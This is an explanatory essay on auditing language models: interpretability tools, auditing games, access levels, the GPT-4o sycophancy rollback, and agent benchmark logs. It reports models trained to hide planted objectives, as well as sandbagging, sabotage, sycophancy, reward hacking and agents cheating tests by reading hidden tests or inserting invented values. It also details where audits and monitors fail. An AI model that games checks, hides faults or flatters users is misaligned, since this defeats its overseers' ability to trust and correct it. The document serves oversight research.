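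These results are about neurons. Researchers use autoencoders partly because individual neurons are hard to interpret, and the resulting features may well have better labels. But the top-example method is the same for both, and in both cases researchers still need to show that the model uses what the label describes.

### Readable features in networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues asked what a good label score shows about an autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size.

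For each autoencoder, another language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features. The researchers scored the labels by "fuzzing", in which a model reads passages with certain tokens marked and uses the label to judge whether the feature fires on those tokens. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores could distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

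Random networks can yield readable features because the input already has structure. Even a random network first converts the word "court" into the same numbers every time. An autoencoder can learn a feature that fires on those numbers, and the label "the word court" would be correct for that feature. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, and label scores fell almost to chance.

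So the labels on random networks may be accurate, but they describe the text rather than anything the network learned. The average label score also did not reflect a difference between trained and random networks in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

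Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture much more from a trained model than from a random one, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of this.

### Repairing the page

The easiest fix is to show examples from every level of strength. Of twenty firings drawn at random from the invented feature, about four would come from legal text. Even three random firings would almost always be enough to cast doubt on the label, since all three would come from legal text less than 1% of the time. The examples also need to come from several kinds of text, because a page that samples every level of strength from a single collection could still repeat the mistake about neuron 221.

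Scoring a label on text the labelling model has not seen helps only if the new text covers the weak firings. If the scorer again takes five of the strongest tokens and five on which the feature does not fire, the label "legal text" will probably score very well, but it will score poorly if the scorer samples all firings equally. The scorer should also include legal passages on which the feature does not fire, since a label can be too broad as well as too narrow.

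An intervention tests whether the feature affects the model's output. Researchers could switch the feature off while the model drafts a contract and see whether the draft gets worse. If it does, the feature matters for legal writing, but they would have to repeat the test on other kinds of text to learn what it does in the other 79% of cases.

Heap and colleagues recommend comparing label scores with those from a random network, which helps auditors judge a set of features as a whole. An average of 0.8 is impressive if random networks score 0.6, but not if they also score 0.8. Auditors can't use this comparison to determine whether a particular page is misleading.

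All these checks take time or computing power, and the format became popular because it saves both. A reasonable compromise is to include examples from a range of activation strengths on every page, and to run interventions only on the features that an audit's conclusion depends on.

### What circuit diagrams leave out

To explain a whole answer, researchers connect features in an attribution graph, a diagram whose links represent estimates of how much each feature contributed to the model's output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to examine an odd response from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

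The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active before the model used the tool, and one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output. The first had the stronger influence, which suggests that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result.

Such a graph can include only what the autoencoder has captured. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some of whom also work on attribution graphs, acknowledge that autoencoder features "can have unpredictable coverage gaps". They add that such methods may miss information that a model doesn't store as a simple sum of directions. A graph also explains only one answer, so it can't show that the model would handle another rigged tool the same way.

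Researchers also prune the graph, deleting parts with small estimated effects, because a complete graph has too many parts to read. Suppose that ten features each supply 5% of the effect on an answer and 250 others each supply 0.2%. A diagram of only the ten strongest would look like a full explanation but account for half of the effect. The other half might be noise or a second process that the model spreads over many features. A caption stating how much of the effect pruning removed would at least warn the reader.

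Even after this simplification, the diagrams are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the company's researchers have learned a great deal from autoencoders and attribution graphs, but that these tools "don't speak for themselves".

### Asking another model what the activations contain

Some newer tools let a researcher ask about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The copy reads a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the program adds an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h:

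h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different sources arrive at a similar strength.

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to the original model, such as its required tone. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, for instance whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle received the activations of some tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Researchers can make unlimited examples of this last kind because the answers are already in the text.

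Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, the original model hinted at a secret word but had learned never to state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, it identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. When researchers trained models on invented facts about fictional people, oracles for three open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%.

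These are real gains on tasks that were difficult because the secrets appeared nowhere in the text. But on the secret-word test, a user would have received a wrong answer about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and usually answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

### Why an oracle's answer can mislead

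*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes three common problems with activation oracles. They invent details, give answers too vague to be wrong, and sometimes reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. In the last case, the answer may be correct, but the user could have learned it by reading the text.

A "no" from an oracle can be especially misleading. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on the Qwen model often answered "no" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But when sycophantic cases were paired with others, it gave "yes" a higher probability relative to "no" for the sycophantic case in 83% of pairs. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, this corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3. The oracle could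 tell the cases apart reasonably well, but its threshold for answering "yes" was far too high. Users who saw only the word "no" would miss this, but showing them the probabilities would let them set a better cut-off.

The oracle may also be unable to describe a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A "no" could therefore reflect a gap in the oracle's training rather than the absence of the concept.

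Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording moved test scores by as much as ten percentage points in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the two options reversed, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

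Repeating a question is another way to spot guesses. In Bauer and colleagues' set-up, their oracle was right 46.6% of the time on the secret-word task. They then sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, with 94.3% of the answers correct. Out of 1,000 items, a user would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong ones and no answer for the other 806, including roughly 280 that the oracle would have answered correctly without the filter.

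This trade-off is worthwhile if following a wrong lead would take an auditor days, but not if the audit has to find every secret. Agreement is also weaker evidence on open questions, because an oracle with a consistent bias will make the same mistake ten times.

Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles mainly by training them on questions about what a model was going to write next rather than about details of its prompt. The new oracles gave more specific answers and hallucinated less, but they still hallucinated often. In many settings, a user could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

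### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

A question can prompt an invented answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that works without one. It uses two copies of the original language model. One reads an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for reducing the average squared error:

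loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. A sparse autoencoder is also meant to rebuild the activation, but it passes the information through a list of features rather than a few paragraphs of text.

The objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the rebuilt activations improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They later paraphrased the finished descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The rebuilt activations were only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

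The finished tools accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, so the descriptions leave out some of what the activations contain. An auditor can't tell from the percentage whether the missing part matters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions also contain false statements "at a substantial rate", and that further training did not lower that rate. A description of a passage about Korean history, for example, might name a source that the passage never mentions. Such errors were usually related to the passage's real subject, which makes them harder to notice. General statements about the topic were right more often than names or quotations.

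### Checking a description against other evidence

An auditor has the original text, so the simplest check is to look for the name or quotation in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true statements made it worse by a larger amount on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single statement.

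None of this directly tests statements about what the model believes or intends, which auditors care about most. The researchers looked for outside confirmation of those statements. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A false description probably would not have led them to those examples.

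The researchers also examined whether descriptions reveal that a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it. Descriptions mentioned testing less often when the test prompts were more realistic, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Mentions also rose or fell when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. This is decent evidence that the tool detects something real, but not that its numbers are accurate.

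The descriptions can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model stated this suspicion openly more often than the descriptions revealed it. The researchers had read only 50 tokens from each long response, but even tokens right next to the open statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test. If a description does not mention a suspicion, an auditor can't conclude that the model had none.

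Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence than an oracle's answers, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question. One of their oracles invented a theory about memorable brand names to explain a response about bypassing electronic locks. They developed the newer tool, so they have an interest in the comparison, and they admit that their oracles had minimal training. Still, their reasoning is sound for leading questions. A description that mentions Russian unprompted is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer that mentions it after a question about Russian.

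The tool uses a lot of computing power because it writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, which makes it impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors of long transcripts must therefore choose which parts to read. The tool helped automated auditors find a planted objective, but auditors who choose poorly could still miss the relevant passage.

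## An auditing contest with unequal access to the model

If an audit finds no hidden fault, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. To find out how often auditors miss things, researchers run auditing games. One group trains a model to have a particular fault, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had human teams play such a game. Their model had learned reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted, as the robot hand did when it blocked the camera. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

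### What four teams can show

The result shows that auditors can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but it gives little indication of how often they would succeed. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval).

Four teams are also too few to measure the effect of access. Suppose three teams can inspect a model's weights and training data, a fourth can only send it questions, and only the fourth fails. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team had to fail, the fourth would be the one to fail a quarter of the time. Teams also differ in skill, how they divide the work, and which theory they happen to try first.

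Repeating the game would help, but people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds that recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. The company therefore had AI agents replay the game, using chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internal activity. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first theory. When the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

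Searching the model's training data and examining its internals mattered most in these replays. The replays are better evidence for wide access than the results of four teams, though they still cover only one model. The researchers also developed their agents on the same game they used to test them, and the agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not. A tool that helps such an agent may not help a human team equally.

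### Levels of access

In an audit, the review interface is the access auditors have to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and read outputs | Run test sets and search for harmful answers |
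| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and permission to train the model further | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study internal activity and look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to their source and choose better tests |

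One argument against relying on queries is that auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 10,000 random queries. Queries can therefore reveal a fault but can't rule one out without further assumptions. They also test the whole product at once, so if a separate filter blocks a harmful answer, the auditor won't learn that the model produced it.

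White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. Gradients show how small changes to an input would affect the output, so a program can adjust an input towards one that causes a failure instead of trying inputs blindly. Auditors can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

Casper and colleagues also think that internal evidence can support a claim that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably can't adapt to that difference. This is stronger evidence than a batch of neutral answers, but it depends on the classifier, which may fail because it uses the wrong activations, just as an activation oracle can answer "no"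 about a concept that is present.

Documentation can help auditors decide where to look. If the people who rated a model's answers came from a narrow group, auditors can test for that group's biases. If the developer has already tested one danger thoroughly, auditors can spend their time on another. The training data itself can also contain serious problems. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found overlooked child-abuse material in widely used datasets.

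Casper and colleagues conclude that audits should state what access the auditors had, and that closer scrutiny requires more access. Most of their evidence concerns what each technique can do, and they do not compare how many faults auditors catch at each level of access.

### The case for queries alone

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor of algorithms, replies that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is an engineer's job. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. The author normally works from all the available historical data about how a system treated real people, so there is no need to guess at useful inputs. If a hospital's system treats Black patients badly, those records can show it whatever its internal reasoning.

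This is a good argument for systems that have already made many decisions and whose harms appear in the records. It applies less well to an unreleased language model, which has no such history, or to a fault that appears only in rare situations.

Queries also make audits easier to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that a black-box test doesn't depend on how a system works inside, so an auditor can ask very different systems the same questions. The paper recommends black-box access as a minimum for every audit. It also says that the answers faithfully reflect what the system would do in practice, but this is true only if the model behaves the same way when it is being tested.

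Wider access also creates security risks. A leak of weights or training methods could expose trade secrets, and people could use a leaked model to cause harm. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these risks but think developers can manage them. A developer could let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without copying the weights, or have the auditors work in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites on similar terms. Contracts and rules on conflicts of interest could add protection, as they do in financial auditing.

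These precautions cost money, and some remain unproven. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing secure and sufficiently flexible remote access is an open problem, since some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors also need time and expertise to use what they receive. Setting up code to train the model further can take weeks unless the developer shares its own.

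### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench lets researchers test auditing tools on many models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in a particular context.

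For each behaviour, some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had behaved that way.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated program drew out confessions, and another model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. The milder version of this training taught the target model to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stricter version also taught it to avoid its original confessions. The researchers made 56 models by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and the two versions of this training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training, and the stricter version cut that to about 2%.

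The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It always had ordinary chat access to the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 set-ups.

Three of the tools send the model unusual inputs. Text completion makes the model continue a raw passage instead of answering as an assistant. User sampling makes it write the user's next message. Prefilling lets the auditor write the opening words of the model's reply. The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions, in which a helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the auditor.

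| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | Queries, with control over their format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Same | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Same | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Same | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | Queries | 30.9% |
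| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

No tool that used the model's internals matched the three best query tools overall. On models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

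The 58% also depends on the mix of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups taught from documents, which implies about 31% on the models taught from conversations. On the hardest group, which was taught from conversations and then trained more strictly against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group best resembles a future model whose fault was not planted.

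These results do not refute Casper and colleagues. None of the tools gave the agent training data, which had helped so much in Anthropic's replays of the earlier game, and none let it train the model further. The comparison also favoured the query tools. The helper model could write inputs to suit the agent's current theory, whereas the tools for reading activations used 50 fixed, generic prompts, which might never trigger a behaviour that needs a particular context.

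Query access can include more than an ordinary user has. Text completion and user sampling require control over the raw input, which a normal chat window does not offer. An auditor with black-box access should ask whether that access includes this control.

### When a tool finds the clue but the auditor misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without an agent by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

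Agents often underused good tools or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed in the models taught from documents. The scaffolding helped because agents no longer had to think of good inputs and keep trying them.

A tool could also distract the agent from a better strategy. With Petri's summaries, agents found models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But agents with the summaries found the models that cared strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with ordinary chat. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them asked about theories that came from Petri. Pushing models towards honesty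 was worse, because they often admitted to faults they did not have.

Sometimes agents saw a clue but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

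In other cases a tool did improve the agents' conclusions. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws, and agents with ordinary chat identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With features from a sparse autoencoder, they identified it in 8, because features about regulation prompted them to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised the count to 14, and scaffolded text completion and prefilling raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that agents rarely found through chat. Scaffolded user sampling made the model generate messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and agents followed this up successfully in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training.

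A more capable agent or an experienced person might close much of this gap. To find out if a new display helps auditors, a developer should still measure the accuracy of their conclusions, because auditors can miss an answer that the display contains.

### Games with harmless models

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, and agents faced no penalty for making nine wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore measures something close to a detection rate, but not a false alarm rate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They say earlier games of this kind, including that of Marks and colleagues, did not.

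An auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute and others was about sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by underperforming on tests. One team prepared two models that did this and three harmless ones with odd habits meant to mislead auditors. The other team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine activations. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

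The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored each sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly, the same as if they had flagged every model.

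This suggests that permission to train a model is useful even when training doesn't settle whether the model is sandbagging, because a developer can still use training to measure the model's true capabilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with planted sandbagging may respond to training more easily than models that develop it in some other way. The game also had only one team of auditors, and their opponents had designed the models to defeat them.

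*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic in which the auditor did much better. The game used two harmless models and three that sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits then correctly classified all five models within two hours, a result that coin tosses would produce one time in 32.

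The researcher worked from the models' behaviour, without reading weights or training data. But the conversations included some of the models' private reasoning, which outside auditors may not see, and nobody had trained the models to hide what they were doing. The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the individual conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler sabotage, which looks like honest mistakes, would be much harder to catch.

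### Outside evaluators in 2026

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied on queries and limited documentation. Developers have since experimented with giving auditors more access. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). This partly addressed the problem of filters hiding a model's behaviour.

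In 2026, both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-level access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

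This gives METR much of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, including information that nobody has written down. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted content. METR says its report will describe the limits of its access.

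Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

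The companies still choose their evaluators and set the terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Financial ties are also a concern because Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

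Six people also can't read everything that a large AI company writes. Jacob Krell of the security vendor Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up. He has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the AuditBench agents also missed faults even when they had the evidence. Anthropic could test METR's team as it tested its own auditor, by including a few models with planted faults among those the team examines and counting how many of the faults it finds.

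## Summary scores and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company about to release a new version of a chatbot has far more to check than anyone can read. It decides whether to release it mostly from summary scores, such as the share of test questions the new version answers correctly or the share of users who prefer its replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after scores of this kind looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

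OpenAI explained the episode briefly in a late April post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Neither post gives any of the scores, so outsiders can't check the company's claim that they looked good.

### What OpenAI's reviewers saw

The update combined several changes to training, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can reinforce agreement, much as evaluators' approval reinforced the robot hand's trick.

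OpenAI's review before a release had four parts.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users who tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
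| Expert testing | Impressions of experienced staff who talked with the model at length | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Not reported |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

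OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against a vague complaint. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The users' response in the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and training had already rewarded the model for earning them. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. The expert testers' impressions were the only reported evidence that didn't depend on a score, and OpenAI gave them less weight.

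### The withdrawal and the new rules

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

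In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it also examined its review of the update. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good, and planned a trial phase for some releases in which volunteers would comment directly on a new model.

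The volunteers could reveal the fault if OpenAI asks them for written comments, such as "it agreed with my terrible business plan." Asking them for more thumbs-up ratings would repeat the original mistake.

Giving testers more power to block a release also risks blocking good updates, and OpenAI's accounts don't let anyone estimate that risk. The company had released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt that all five were slightly off, their warning about this one would have meant little. We know that they raised a concern about a bad update, but not how often they raise concerns about good ones. OpenAI could find out by recording each tester's verdict before every release and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

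### How an average hides a decline

GPT-4o's reviewers had no score for the fault. A score that does measure a fault can still hide it if gains elsewhere outweigh the loss. For example, a developer might test two versions of a model on 1,000 tasks, 900 of them routine and 100 rare.

| Invented example | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks passed (of 900) | 882 (98%) | 891 (99%) | +9 |
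| Rare tasks passed (of 100) | 40 (40%) | 35 (35%) | −5 |
| All tasks passed (of 1,000) | 922 (92.2%) | 926 (92.6%) | +4 |

The overall pass rate weights each group by its share of the tasks:

change in overall rate = 0.9 × (+1 point) + 0.1 × (−5 points) = +0.4 points

A reviewer who sees only the bottom row will approve the new version. The total would still have risen if the model had lost eight rare tasks instead of five. An average that counted the two groups equally would have fallen from 69% to 67%.

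Which average to use depends on how much harm each failure does. The new version avoids nine routine failures and adds five rare ones, so it does more harm overall if a rare failure is more than 1.8 times as bad as a routine one. That could easily be true if the routine tasks are requests for recipes and the rare ones are messages from people in crisis.

Developers often compare versions of a model on an evaluation dashboard, a screen that shows each version's score on each test. Adding a row for rare tasks would expose the decline in this example. But a dashboard can't show results for a test that nobody has written, so a reviewer of the GPT-4o update could have studied every row and found no mention of sycophancy. Developers could at least list, beside the scores, the risks that staff have discussed but not tested.

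### What agents' logs contained

Scores can mislead in another way when the model is an agent, because a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, usually scores only the result. The log records how the agent got there. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total. They then used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts, violated instructions and other problems.

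Some agents had earned points without doing the work. In CORE-Bench, an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report a result. One agent read an axis label in the code without running anything, and another edited the script to insert invented values. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents came across the official answer online in eight cases, though some chose not to use it.

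Failures with the same score can differ greatly in harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In a simulated airline service, TAU-bench, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000, which counts as one failed task in an accuracy score.

In other logs, Kapoor and colleagues found signs that scores were too low. In about 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The researchers can't tell how many of these tasks the agents would have completed without the obstacle, since removing it might only have exposed another.

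The most serious finding from the log search was that the worked examples TAU-bench's official agent learned from included real test tasks. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and it discarded the accuracy results. The team says it might have published inflated scores if it hadn't checked the logs.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much one decision about the logs can change a score. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon doesn't mean how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure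 it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In some tasks, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

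| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed tasks within the rules, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved a task honestly but cheated. Counting it as success measures how often the model got the expected result by any means. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks, so this method is less neutral than it seems.

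The estimates differ so much partly because they depend on a few long tasks. Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. If success falls steadily each time the length doubles, the horizon is eight hours. But if counting cheats as successes raises the sixteen-hour figure to 60%, the model succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks, and the researchers have to extrapolate to a horizon beyond them.

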